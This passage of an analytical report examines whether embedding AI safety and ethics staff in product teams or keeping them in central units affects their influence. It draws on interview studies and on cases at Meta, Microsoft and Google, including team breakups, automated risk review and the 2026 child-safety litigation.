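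These samples are small and self-selected. Fewer than one in six of the people Ali and colleagues contacted gave an interview, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or worries about privacy. People with the worst experiences may have been the most afraid to talk or the most eager to, so the direction of the bias is hard to guess. The interviewees also judged their own influence, and the researchers didn't check their accounts against launch records.

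None of the three studies was designed to compare embedded staff with a central unit, and none compared the harm from a company's products before and after it moved its safety staff. Their evidence on embedding comes from remarks people made while describing their jobs. The studies also focus on problems like unfair treatment and misinformation, so their results may apply less well to people who test models for knowledge of weapons.

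### Learning about the product

Central safety staff can spend much of their time finding out what their company is building. One person Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had belonged to a team with its own engineers and designers, "but we didn't have a product". The team had to look for products to work on. A researcher on a newly formed ethics team relied on what they called "folk knowledge", picked up from colleagues, to learn which systems needed an audit and which still lacked the data for one.

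Ahlawat and colleagues describe ethics teams inside product or engineering divisions, for example in groups that built shared machine-learning tools. These teams knew more about upcoming products, so they could plan their work around the riskiest ones. But they had moved as a group and still worked together, unlike safety staff who are each sent to a separate product manager.

The interviews also support the companies' claim that early advice works better. Ali and colleagues heard about good experiences with product teams that asked for help while still choosing an idea. More often, teams asked after training their model, when any large change threatened the launch date. One ethics worker thought most of the resulting anger would disappear if the conversation started sooner. However, the people who gave this advice were mostly outside the product team, so their experience isn't evidence for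 embedding.

Working in a product organisation doesn't guarantee access either. A product manager on one such organisation's ethics team told Ahlawat and colleagues that other teams sometimes kept their release dates secret, which made it hard to start on a problem that would take months to fix.

### Product teams that don't ask for a review

Without a rule requiring it, a product team can choose whether to work with a central safety team. Ahlawat and colleagues found that the teams that agreed were often those whose members had a personal interest in ethics and some time to spare. If those teams are also the most careful, central reviewers spend their time where it is least needed.

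A director at a large technology company, whom Ali and colleagues call Siva, had never consulted his company's fairness team, although academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. He said that a small team couldn't keep auditing every product and that each product group had its own standards. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company, and a safety team can't influence managers who don't know it exists. Six acquaintances are not a representative sample of the industry, however.

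This may be the best argument in any of the interviews for embedding safety staff. A manager with a reviewer on his own team knows she exists and will find it awkward to refuse to meet her. He can still ignore her advice, though, and Siva's attitude suggests one reason he might.

In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd studied employees responsible for ethics at their companies, whom they called "ethics owners". They argued that three common beliefs in Silicon Valley work against these employees: that technology can solve social problems, that the market should decide what a company builds, and that talented engineers can be trusted to judge their own work. Some product teams in Ahlawat and colleagues' study held a version of the last belief. They thought they understood their own systems best, so they made ethical decisions without consulting the ethics team,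 and ethics staff sometimes had to redo the work. An embedded reviewer would at least be present when her colleagues made such decisions, but she would have to persuade people who share that belief.

### A scientist on loan

An applied scientist whom Ahlawat and colleagues call P15 gives the most detailed account of working inside product teams. P15's ethics team had begun to embed its members in product teams for particular projects. The projects started at different stages of development and gave the ethics staff different amounts of information and support.

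When P15 joined one major project, someone told P15 that the product would ship in three months and added, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Some product teams gave ethics staff no way to test a system as customers would experience it, so P15's colleagues had to write their own programs to collect the system's answers. On a generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to block certain sensitive requests and responses. The product team refused because it saw the feature as exciting and easy to sell, but it accepted more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system.

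P15 therefore changed part of a product but couldn't change the part that worried the ethics team most. This is one person's account, and it can't show whether a central reviewer would have achieved more. P15 was also on loan to the product team rather than permanently under a product manager. P15's company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, which makes the remark about the three-month deadline more troubling than it would be at a company with no rules.

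Other interviewees also found it easier to measure a problem than to get it fixed. Measuring rarely delays anybody, but a fix may take engineers' time or remove something customers like. One ethics team persuaded its company to add a fairness measure to the software that compares two versions of a product on real users. Engineers could then see how a change affected fairness alongside its effect on business, but a team member said getting them to act on the figure was a separate problem.

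### Arguments a product manager will accept

Safety staff who need a product manager's agreement learn to describe harm in terms the manager already cares about. Rakova and colleagues found that people embedded in product teams often had to express their work as clicks, new users or churn (the rate at which customers leave). A reviewer of the note-keeping chatbot could use such figures to argue for more accurate notes, since mistakes annoy users, but she would struggle to argue for a limit on how long teenagers confide in it, because the limit would make the figures look worse.

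A doctoral student named Kate, who had worked in ethics roles at several companies, told Ali and colleagues that she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. James was an intern at a company that earned money from its users' attention. His team looked for proof that leaving a harmful part of the platform unrestricted would cost more than restricting it, but he never saw any that was strong enough.

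Ali and colleagues see the appeal to quality as a way for ethics workers to make their concerns part of a company's ordinary business. Ahlawat and colleagues focus more on the harms it leaves out. The appeal works when a chatbot invents facts, because customers dislike that too, but a harm to a small group may never show up in a product's main metrics. One engineer interviewed by Ahlawat's team wanted to promote better local civic content on a social media platform. The product team resisted because the project affected too little of the platform's content to help the team reach its goals.

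Some ethics staff reduced their requests before anyone had refused them, because they could predict the product team's answer. This is direct evidence of the self-censorship that critics of embedding worry about. But most of them worked on dedicated ethics teams, so reporting to a product manager can't fully explain it. A central reviewer who depends on product managers' cooperation has a similar reason to ask for less. The pressure is probably greater on an embedded reviewer, because her manager can also rate her by clicks and new users.

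The studies differ on how much authority safety staff want. People at Rakova and colleagues' workshop wanted a veto. Several of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees thought their job was to supply accurate information, and that product managers should weigh it against other goals. One interviewee, P15, disliked seeing ethics give way to speed but still thought this arrangement was right.

The workshop attracted people from universities, government and civil society, who don't have to launch products, and this may account for much of the difference. Alternatively, people who work closely with product teams may come to accept the limits of their role, much as Waldman found among privacy staff. Or they may have learned enough about the product to see the drawbacks of caution. Interviews can't distinguish between these explanations, because a person would describe her view the same way in each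 case.

### Influence through personal contacts

Without formal authority, safety staff have to persuade people one at a time. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, told Ali and colleagues that he would find out who had the most influence on a product team before deciding whom to invite to a presentation of his results. Ayesha, a doctoral student who had worked at several technology companies, needed engineers' help but worried about messaging them too often. An embedded reviewer can avoid some of these difficulties because she sees the engineers every day. But her contacts are on one product team and may be of little use when she needs help from another.

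A reorganisation can destroy these contacts even if the safety staff don't move, because a central reviewer also loses them when product teams break up. James had three bosses during a three-month internship. He couldn't find out what earlier employees had tried, which made it harder to avoid repeating their projects. He thought managers were treating the company's structure like a website, making small changes to see whether the figures improved.

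Breaking up a central unit can therefore reduce its members' influence for a while, even if the new arrangement is better in the long run. A researcher who interviewed them three months after the move would hear about lost contacts and unfamiliar managers, and might blame embedding for problems that any reorganisation would cause, while one who waited two years would miss those who had already left. Interviewing the same people several times would help, but none of the three studies did this.

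Spreading safety staff across product teams can also separate them from the people who teach them the job. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. One of these studies found that practitioners learn much of this work from mentors and from peers who do the same job. Another found engineers running every fairness test in a software package without understanding the tests, then using the results to justify their model. A lone specialist in a product team might catch that mistake, but she may have no one nearby who can check her own work.

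### Who pays for raising a problem

Dave, the trust and safety worker, told Ali and colleagues that he had started the AI ethics work at a previous employer. He left because he expected to be the one to discover a serious fault just before or after a launch, and he saw no protection for whistleblowers there. He added that the people who have to tell a team to cancel a launch are often too junior to make that decision.

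Several interviewees thought the danger was greater for people from marginalised groups. Ayesha, a Black woman, said that people who had faced discrimination were often the most committed to the work, which made them more likely to speak up. Many interviewees cited Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 was widely reported.

Managers can also keep staff from raising concerns. A data scientist who volunteered for a responsible-AI team told Rakova and colleagues about noticing ethical concerns and struggling to communicate between their own managers and that team. The managers weren't open to scrutiny, and more senior people made the decisions. An embedded reviewer is in much the same position, between an ordinary manager and safety specialists. If the company had closed the responsible-AI team, the volunteer would have had no specialists to tell.

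People in the same study said colleagues listened to their concerns because of their own seniority. This complicates comparisons between central and embedded staff. If a company puts a senior engineer in a product team and a recent graduate in a central unit, or the reverse, a difference in their influence could come from rank rather than from where they work.

Ordinary performance reviews put pressure on people too. Volunteers told Rakova and colleagues that they didn't know how to present responsible-AI work in these reviews, and Ali and colleagues found that companies judged people by product goals rather than by that work. These findings fit the two-task model, in which a reward for shipping draws effort away from safety review, but they don't test it, because neither study measured how people divided their time.

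### When a review is compulsory

Companies have made this work more formal since most of these interviews. Deng and colleagues found that studies published since 2023 describe more specialised jobs and established procedures. They also found that some teams now consider fairness while still defining the problem a model should solve. A few companies count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development.

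That figure covers every year since 2019, so it can't show whether the problem has become less common. The improvement is also uncertain, because later researchers often interviewed different people at different companies, and a study of employees with official ethics jobs will naturally find more official procedures. In one of the few exceptions, a researcher returned in 2023 to the 26 practitioners she had interviewed in 2020. They thought the industry had begun to take AI ethics more seriously, but that doesn't show they had gained more power over launches. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft has reorganised its own safety staff, though the review's conclusions are unflattering to the industry.

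Making review compulsory probably increases safety staff's influence more than changing where they sit. One participant told Ahlawat and colleagues that ethics staff at first had to go "banging on virtual doors" to get product teams to take part. Executives later backed making the review mandatory, and it became another step before release, like privacy and security checks. At companies with such reviews, ethics staff could require the most important changes before a launch and leave others for later. Senior leaders sometimes read the documents closely enough to question whether a team had reported only its best results.

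Ethics staff also gained influence when they could involve somebody a product manager had to obey. One participant said that if a single lawyer called something a legal requirement, no executive could overrule it. Others had more control during an election or a public scandal, when the company feared for its reputation. But lawyers' support could also change a team's work. A participant who had worked on explaining AI decisions to users saw it shift towards legal compliance, and felt that the team was now serving the company rather than the people who used its products.

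A compulsory review can also produce the records that these studies lack. Ahlawat and colleagues recommend counting how often a company approves a product change that exceeds an agreed limit for bias. A company could collect this figure before and after it embeds its reviewers. Suppose 40 changes exceed the limit in the year before the move, and the company releases 24 of them (60%) unchanged. The next year, 10 exceed it and the company releases 3 (30%).

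The fall in the share released unchanged, from 60% to 30%, may not mean that embedding has worked, because the reviewers also got only 7 changes fixed or stopped, compared with 16 the year before. Early advice may have prevented the other problems, or the reviewers may have been too busy helping with launches to look for them. To find out, the company would need somebody outside the product teams to retest a random sample of changes from both years.

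## Do dispersed teams keep their people and powers? Facebook and Meta, 2020 to 2026

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, broke up three safety units between December 2020 and November 2023. Most of their remaining staff were due to move to other jobs at the company. Much less is public about what happened to their work, and there is little sign that any of the units could have stopped a launch even before it was broken up.

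### Civic Integrity as a separate team

The Civic Integrity team tried to limit election misinformation and other harmful political content on Facebook. According to Bloomberg's *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content*, the team grew out of a product team that built election-day reminders. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, agreed to create it in 2018 but at first gave it no extra staff, so a small group had to police political content while still building election tools.

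Much of what outsiders know about the team comes from internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former member. They show that the team faced high barriers whenever it wanted to launch a safety measure, and had to explain how the measure might affect growth and engagement.

Some of the team's measures were also too weak. In October 2019 an employee warned that Facebook's ranking algorithms were cancelling out the team's work, because they sometimes amplified a post hundreds of times. If the algorithms multiplied a post's reach by 300 and the team then cut it by 90%, the post would still reach 30 times as many people as it would have without either change.

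Employees proposed going further and demoting "deep reshares", posts passed on by someone who isn't a friend or follower of the original author. The team estimated that this could significantly reduce misinformation. Haugen said Facebook refused because people would have seen less content. Joe Osborne, a spokesman, said the company did use the measure, but rarely, because it also affected harmless posts.

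Another department, Public Policy, had more power over such changes. Its staff dealt with elected officials, and an internal document from December 2020 says the department would "commonly veto launches which have significant negative impacts on politically sensitive actors". The document's author wanted a firewall between the people with political roles and the people designing the platform. Osborne replied that the team setting Facebook's content standards also consulted other departments, including safety. But if the document is accurate, Civic Integrity had less influence than Public Policy even as a separate unit.

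### The merger and the Capitol attack

In December 2020, a month after the US presidential election, Facebook began moving the team's roughly 300 members into Central Integrity, a larger organisation under a vice president, Guy Rosen. The Information, which saw the internal memos, reported that the team's head, Samidh Chakrabarti, was on leave and would probably look for another role when he returned. His staff joined another safety organisation rather than reporting to product managers, so their experience is evidence of what happens when a unit loses its leader and separate identity, but it provides little evidence about embedding safety staff in product teams.

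In October 2021, Rosen denied that Facebook had disbanded the team, though he did not dispute that its staff had moved. He said the company had integrated the team so that methods developed for elections could help with other subjects, such as health. Haugen, however, told Bloomberg's reporters and Congress that the team's breakup had made her aware of Facebook's "conflicts of interest between its own profits and the common good".

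They disagreed about whether the work kept its importance. A former member of the team told TIME that many people left the company and that the remaining teams had much less power to change anything. This is the most direct claim that the merger reduced the staff's authority, but it comes from one unnamed person and includes no count of departures or rejected proposals.

Five weeks after the breakup, supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol. Some of them had organised on Facebook. The same former member said dissolving the team had made it harder for the company to respond.

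A group of US senators also mentioned the breakup in a letter to Zuckerberg, published by Vote Smart, a website that collects politicians' statements. Most of the letter is about Facebook's decision to switch off safeguards it had introduced for the election. The senators cited reports that Facebook did this because the safeguards might be limiting the platform's growth. Facebook began removing the safeguards shortly after the vote, so some of the damage could have occurred even if the team had stayed together.

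The senators asked who had decided to disband the team, when and why. The answers might have shown whether the company expected to lose any capacity. The senators also criticised Facebook for refusing its Oversight Board's recommendation to study the platform's part in the attack. Without such a study, the evidence linking the breakup to the attack is a former insider's judgement and the order of events.

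The breakup's effect on Haugen is better documented because she described it herself. She left Facebook in 2021, filed eight complaints with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and testified to the Senate that October. According to Fortune (2021), she told senators that Facebook knew its algorithm could quickly lead children from healthy recipes to pro-anorexia material. A company that breaks up a safety unit to reduce internal criticism may therefore face more public criticism. But many of the failures in Haugen's documents date from 2019, when Civic Integrity still existed.

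### Responsible Innovation

When Meta broke up its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people in September 2022, it said it would reassign most of them but couldn't guarantee them all jobs, according to Taylor. The company had just reported its first fall in revenue since going public, and its share price had more than halved that year.

Two months later, Meta laid off about 11,000 employees, and in March 2023 it announced another 10,000 job cuts. Someone who moved to a product team in September could have lost that job by the following summer. Meta's announcement of the breakup can't show how many former members stayed, so it is weak evidence that the company kept their skills.

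The team's tasks are even harder to trace. Meta claimed that more people were now doing responsible innovation within product teams, but that doesn't show whether anyone took over the team's earlier work, such as helping to keep race filters out of Facebook's dating app.

The Responsible Innovation team's role seems to have been mainly advisory, so it probably had no veto to lose. Outsiders have not tied a particular harm to its closure, which is a reason not to blame the closure for Meta's later problems. But we would also expect outsiders to find no link if other teams didn't record the kinds of harm that Responsible Innovation examined.

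### Responsible AI before and after November 2023

The Responsible AI team, which dated from 2019, was already weak when Meta dispersed it. The company had moved it into the Social Impact group in 2022, then laid off some members early in 2023. Business Insider reported that the layoffs had left a shell of a team, and that the team had little autonomy because its projects required long negotiations with other groups before anyone could carry them out.

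This makes it misleading to compare Meta's products before and after November 2023. If the products became more harmful, the layoffs or the move to Social Impact might be the cause. If they didn't, the team may have had too little influence for its absence to matter.

Most of the remaining members went to the generative AI group, and some went to AI infrastructure. Meta said those in generative AI would "continue to support relevant cross-Meta efforts on responsible AI development and use", according to The Financial Express. A safety specialist could cite that promise to justify spending a week on a problem in another group's product, but her own manager would have little reason to encourage it.

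TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* gives several explanations from outside analysts. Michael Bennett of Northeastern University thought Meta might have wanted the staff to contribute more to revenue, or might have expected legal compliance to matter more than in-house ethics advice. Nikhil Lai of the research firm Forrester linked the move to Meta's cost-cutting drive, which the company called its "year of efficiency". Kashyap Kompella, who runs another analyst firm, thought it made sense to move ethics staff closer to engineers, but said a company still needed separate oversight of risk and compliance. Meta didn't answer TechTarget's questions, so these explanations are informed guesses.

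The groups that received the staff also changed. In 2025 Meta reorganised its AI work under a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and in October it cut about 600 jobs there. A safety specialist embedded in a product group can lose her position because the group closes or shrinks, even if nobody has decided that the company needs less safety work.

In June 2026 Meta hired an existing team from the security start-up Virtue AI, which was close to the opposite of dispersal. The team left four months later. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, blamed "clashing work styles" and said Superintelligence Labs was still working on AI safety, alignment and the risks of advanced models, according to Stocktwits' *META Parts Ways With Virtue AI Hires*. It is unclear from his explanation whether Meta and the team disagreed about safety or about something more ordinary.

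### Who approved the chatbot rules

In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz reported for Reuters on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to Reuters' later article *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico for teen mental health fund*.

According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. The company therefore had a review process, and it included at least one person whose job involved thinking about harm. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but said the examples were mistakes that contradicted its policies. It removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an inquiry the next day and asked Meta for drafts of the rules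 and the names of the people responsible.

The connection between the breakup of Responsible AI and the rules is an inference. Meta had sent most of that team to the generative AI group 21 months before the report, but the list of departments that approved the rules doesn't show whether any former member saw them. If former members were working nearby and nobody asked them, embedding had failed to give them the early influence that Meta promised. If they read the rules and agreed, keeping them in a separate unit might have changed nothing.

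Court papers from New Mexico show more clearly who had power over the chatbots. Reuters reported in January 2026 that, according to internal messages filed by the state, child-safety staff had objected to romantic chatbots in early 2024. One employee wrote that staff had pushed for controls to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that leaders of the generative AI group had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Stone accused the state of choosing documents selectively, and said the documents showed that Zuckerberg had wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users.

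If the employee's account is accurate, Meta's child safety staff noticed the danger and raised it, but couldn't overrule a product group that had the chief executive's support. A Responsible AI team with little autonomy would probably have lost the same argument.

### Replacing reviewers with software

Meta's clearest transfer of power came in 2025, when it began to automate much of its product risk review. NPR reported in May, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of risks to privacy and society. Until then, human reviewers had done nearly all of these assessments, and new features needed their approval before reaching billions of users.

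In the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire about its project. It then usually gets an instant decision, with a list of risks that an AI system has identified and conditions for the launch. The team checks for itself that it has met the conditions. A person reviews the project if it involves a new kind of risk or if the team asks for a human review.

The result depends on what the product team writes. Suppose the manager of the note-keeping chatbot has to say whether the feature collects health information. He may answer no because he thinks of the notes as a record of users' preferences. A human reviewer reading his plan might ask what happens when someone mentions a diagnosis, but an automated system that relies on his answer may never check for that.

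Zvika Krieger, who had led Responsible Innovation, told NPR that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that Meta doesn't judge them mainly on privacy. His point matches the two-task model of a reviewer, except that Meta gives part of the review to product managers and engineers, who already have a reason to finish quickly.

Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex problems. But the documents NPR saw showed that it was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Both accounts can be true if Meta considers some decisions in those areas low-risk. An outsider would need to know how Meta sorts decisions by risk and how often human reviewers disagree with the software.

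In October 2025 Meta also cut jobs in its risk organisation. Michel Protti, who ran privacy and compliance for its products, told staff that automated controls had reduced the need for manual reviews. This went further than dispersal, because some reviewers lost their jobs and the rest lost part of their authority. The change doesn't prove that reviews got worse, since software could apply a simple rule more consistently than hundreds of people.

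Meta then automated more of its content moderation. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) relays reporting by The Guardian that layoffs shrank some moderation teams by half or two thirds. Employees said the AI tools handled nuance badly, especially in languages other than English, and removed legitimate posts. Meta replied that its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and caught 10% more violations.

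Those averages could hide serious problems in particular languages. The group Repro Uncensored recorded 657 account removals on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, about six times the monthly rate of 2025, when it recorded 210 in the whole year. But the group may simply have received more reports, and its figures don't separate mistaken removals from correct ones.

### Researchers and company lawyers

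In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed evidence of harm to children in virtual reality. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a family said strangers had sexually propositioned a child under ten. He said Meta had ordered the researchers to delete the recording.

Sattizahn also said the company's lawyers had tightened their control of research after Haugen's disclosures. The Civic Integrity breakup may have indirectly led to this, if it helped turn Haugen into a whistleblower and her leak then made Meta more cautious about its own research. Both steps are plausible, but Haugen's own account supports only the first, and the second depends on his interpretation of the company's motives.

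Meta called the allegations nonsense and said it had approved nearly 180 studies related to its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety and wellbeing. That answers a claim that Meta banned research on the subject altogether, but not a claim that researchers had to leave out what they found.

In the District of Columbia ruling on Meta's research on teenagers, the judge found that company lawyers had advised other Meta researchers to block or limit their work, which supports part of the researchers' complaint. Meta described the messages as "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*.

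### Safety work as evidence in court

Several cases against Meta over harm to young users reached a verdict, ruling or settlement in 2026. Lawyers on both sides used the company's internal safety work as evidence.

| Case | Outcome | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, March 2026 | Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about safety | Jury verdict; Meta planned to appeal |
| Los Angeles, March 2026 | Instagram and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features | Jury verdict |
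| New Mexico, August 2026 | Meta to pay $567 million and change its platforms | Judge's ruling; Meta planned to appeal |
| 29 states, August 2026 | Meta to pay up to $17.1 billion | Settlement without admission of liability |

New Mexico tried its case against Meta in two parts. A jury considered whether the company had broken consumer protection law, and in May Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the claim that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance (New Mexico Courts, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). He found that the platforms were "a significant contributing cause" of a mental health crisis among the state's teenagers (Hendrix, 2026).

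His explanation, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026), was that the platforms optimise engagement even where this harms teenagers. This finding concerns the products and what the company wanted from them. It fits the critics' suspicion that Meta's safety staff were working against the company's main goal, but it doesn't identify the breakup of a team as a cause. Biedscheid also ordered Meta to prevent children in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots.

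The federal case included more direct claims about safety staff. In a filing described by Carrier Management (2025), plaintiffs alleged that Meta had delayed measures against child predators for years because it worried about growth, and had pressed safety staff to circulate arguments for doing nothing. They also alleged that Zuckerberg had rejected or ignored requests for more child-safety funding from Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global public policy. TechSpot reported a further claim that managers gave low priority to safety engineers' attempts to reduce harmful content. Stone denied that Meta had deliberately hidden negative findings.

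If the plaintiffs were right, the company asked safety staff to help justify a decision they were supposed to challenge. Critics fear that embedding creates a similar conflict of interest, but the alleged pressure came from the company's concern about growth, and keeping the staff in a separate unit might not have removed it. If the filing describes Clegg's requests correctly, they also show that seniority doesn't guarantee resources.

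In June 2026 the court refused to dismiss the states' case before trial, according to the California Attorney General's *Ahead of Meta Trial, Attorney General Bonta Secures Critical Win* (2026). The decision didn't establish that the allegations were true.

At the trial in August, Arturo Béjar testified that Meta's internal studies had found young users encountering harmful experiences far more often than the company admitted. Béjar had worked on safety as an engineering director from 2009 to 2015 and returned as a contractor from 2019 to 2021, according to the National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026). He left before Meta broke up its Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI teams.

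The states also questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about Take a Break, a feature that encourages people to close the app. He had promoted it in public, while an internal document showed that 1.8% of teenagers used it. A team can count a safety feature as an achievement even if hardly anyone turns it on, so a company that wants to know whether its embedded staff are effective has reason to measure how many users a feature protects as well as how many features the staff persuade engineers to build.

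George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, testified that the wellbeing team existed partly to protect the company from lawsuits, according to the Daily Journal's *Ex-Meta scientist says wellbeing team partly aimed to shield company from lawsuits* (2026). If so, one of Meta's reasons for keeping a named safety team had little to do with reducing harm. Mosseri denied that lawyers' changes to a report on teenage safety were a cover-up and said he wasn't encouraging his team to hide anything, according to KTVU's *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (2026).

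The trial ended before the court could decide between these accounts. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved a settlement on 26 August, hours after the parties filed it. *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* (Atkins, 2026) reports that during the hearing she raised concerns about how Meta was handling confidential communications with its lawyers.

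Reports of the settlement amount differ because part of it is conditional. Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States* (2026) gives about $12.2 billion over ten years, rising to $17.1 billion if, among other conditions, rival platforms accept comparable obligations. *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B* (de Andres and Alacaci, 2026) gives a total of about $18 billion, citing Meta. The full $17.1 billion would average $1.7 billion a year, while Meta's profit was about $16 billion in one quarter. The payment alone may do little to change what Meta's managers gain from engagement.

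The agreement may have more effect on oversight. Meta and a committee of the participating states will choose an independent auditor to check whether the company makes the promised changes. The auditor will have broad access to information and may take concerns directly to the attorneys general, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta also accepted a ban on misleading statements about its safety features, so an embedded employee who finds that a feature doesn't work as advertised can cite a legal reason to correct the claim.

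Hunton's summary includes no rule about how Meta must organise its safety staff. The company could put them in product teams, gather them in a central unit or replace more of their reviews with software, as long as it made the required changes for young users. The auditor's work covers only those changes, so it leaves out most of the AI risks the Responsible AI team had examined.

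## Does the reporting line matter when leaders want speed? Microsoft, Google, xAI and Anthropic

According to one Meta employee's message, leaders of the company's generative AI group refused to let parents turn chatbots off and cited a decision by Mark Zuckerberg. If chief executives usually settle disputes like this, a safety reviewer's reporting line hardly matters, because the same person can overrule both a reviewer embedded in a product team and the head of a separate unit. Microsoft, Google, xAI and Anthropic provide a rough test of this idea. Google, for instance, moved its safety staff several times under one chief executive, and Microsoft had the same chief executive when its ethics team was largest and when the team was closed.

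### Microsoft closes one unit and keeps another

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team peaked at about 30 people in 2020 and had about seven after the reorganisation of October 2022. The reorganisation may have removed fewer than 23 people, since some may have left earlier.

John Montgomery, the executive in charge of the team, said in a recording obtained by Platformer that the pressure for speed came from chief technology officer Kevin Scott and chief executive Satya Nadella. He refused to reconsider because "the pressures remain the same". OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, so Microsoft was in a hurry even before that product succeeded.

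When Microsoft relaunched its Bing search engine with AI in early 2023, it told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. At that rate, a one-month delay in gaining a point would cost about $167 million in revenue. A reviewer who wants a month's delay must persuade an executive that the risk outweighs that loss, even though few harms to users have a known dollar value.

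In its memo about Bing Image Creator, the team tried to make a commercial argument, warning that complaints from artists could damage Microsoft's brand. It also questioned new OpenAI terms that gave users full ownership of images that might closely copy someone's work. Employees say Microsoft adopted neither of the memo's main proposals, while Microsoft says it changed the tool before launch. Both accounts can be true if the company made other changes.

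The tool launched in a few countries in October 2022, the month of the reorganisation, so the team probably wrote its warning while it was still a larger, separate unit. The transfers are therefore unlikely to explain why Microsoft rejected its proposals. The remaining members said they were too few to carry out their plans. On 6 March 2023, Montgomery told them on a video call that the company was eliminating the team.

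Microsoft released its Bing chatbot between the reorganisation and the closure of the ethics team. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, wrote that the chatbot's safeguards had failed to stop it behaving like a "toxic creep". The team had been studying the risks of OpenAI's technology across Microsoft's products, so a larger team might have caught the problem. But executives might have only partly followed its advice, as they had with an earlier memo.

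The Office of Responsible AI survived under the same chief executive and the same competitive pressure. It belonged to the legal and corporate affairs organisation, outside Montgomery's control. A spokesperson told Meyer that Microsoft had increased the office's scale and scope. Its survival is the best evidence from Microsoft that a reporting line matters. However, an office that writes rules and reviews sensitive cases may slow product teams less than colleagues who question each design, so leaders may have had less reason to close it. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Meyer that Microsoft had spread ethical principles through the company, but that the effort was "probably not long-term stable" without the Ethics and Society team at its centre.

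### Google overrules its reviewers, then moves them

Google's Ethical AI group, led by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, was part of the company's research division. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper that criticised large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. The company dismissed Mitchell in February 2021 for what it called breaches of its code of conduct.

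When Google put Marian Croak in charge of its responsible-AI work that month, she was to report to Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI (Fortune, 2021). BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* reported that some of the researchers believed Dean and other leaders had racial and gender blind spots. The reorganisation gave the researchers a new manager but left Dean above her. Samy Bengio, a research manager whom the group regarded as an ally, resigned on 6 April.

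The dispute was about criticism of a technology Google was developing, rather than a launch date. Pressure to launch became much clearer in December 2022, when Google's leaders declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. According to HR Reporter's *Google workers question ethics of Bard chatbot*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, Jen Gennai then told the Responsible Innovation team, which she led, that they might have to compromise so that Google's chatbot, Bard, could launch sooner. The article also reports that she overruled her team's risk evaluation, which found that Bard wasn't ready and could cause harm.

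Other employees had also tested Bard. One called it "a pathological liar", and another found that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, according to Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of Bloomberg's article. Google released Bard in March 2023, calling it an experiment and warning users that it could be inaccurate. Gennai said the decision wasn't solely hers, according to 9to5Google, and the company said it was still investing in the teams that apply its AI principles.

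The Responsible Innovation team worked in Google's compliance office, within global affairs, so Bard's developers didn't manage its members. If the employees' account is right, this separation failed because the pressure reached the reviewers through the head of their own unit. Giving her a veto wouldn't have helped, since she was the one who overruled them. The reviewers needed a way to send their original finding to someone above her, such as a board committee.

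Gennai left the role in January 2024, and Google moved most of her team of about 30 people to trust and safety without layoffs, WIRED reported in *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. The team's reach was already limited because a council inside Google DeepMind reviewed the Gemini models, the company's most important.

Three months later, Pichai moved Google Research's responsible-AI teams to DeepMind to bring them closer to the models. He also promised clearer accountability, standard launch requirements for AI features and more testing by people who try to break the products. In the same memo, he described the company's wider reorganisation as a way to "improve velocity and execution". Speed and safety needn't conflict here, since a product team that knows the requirements in advance can avoid a late redesign.

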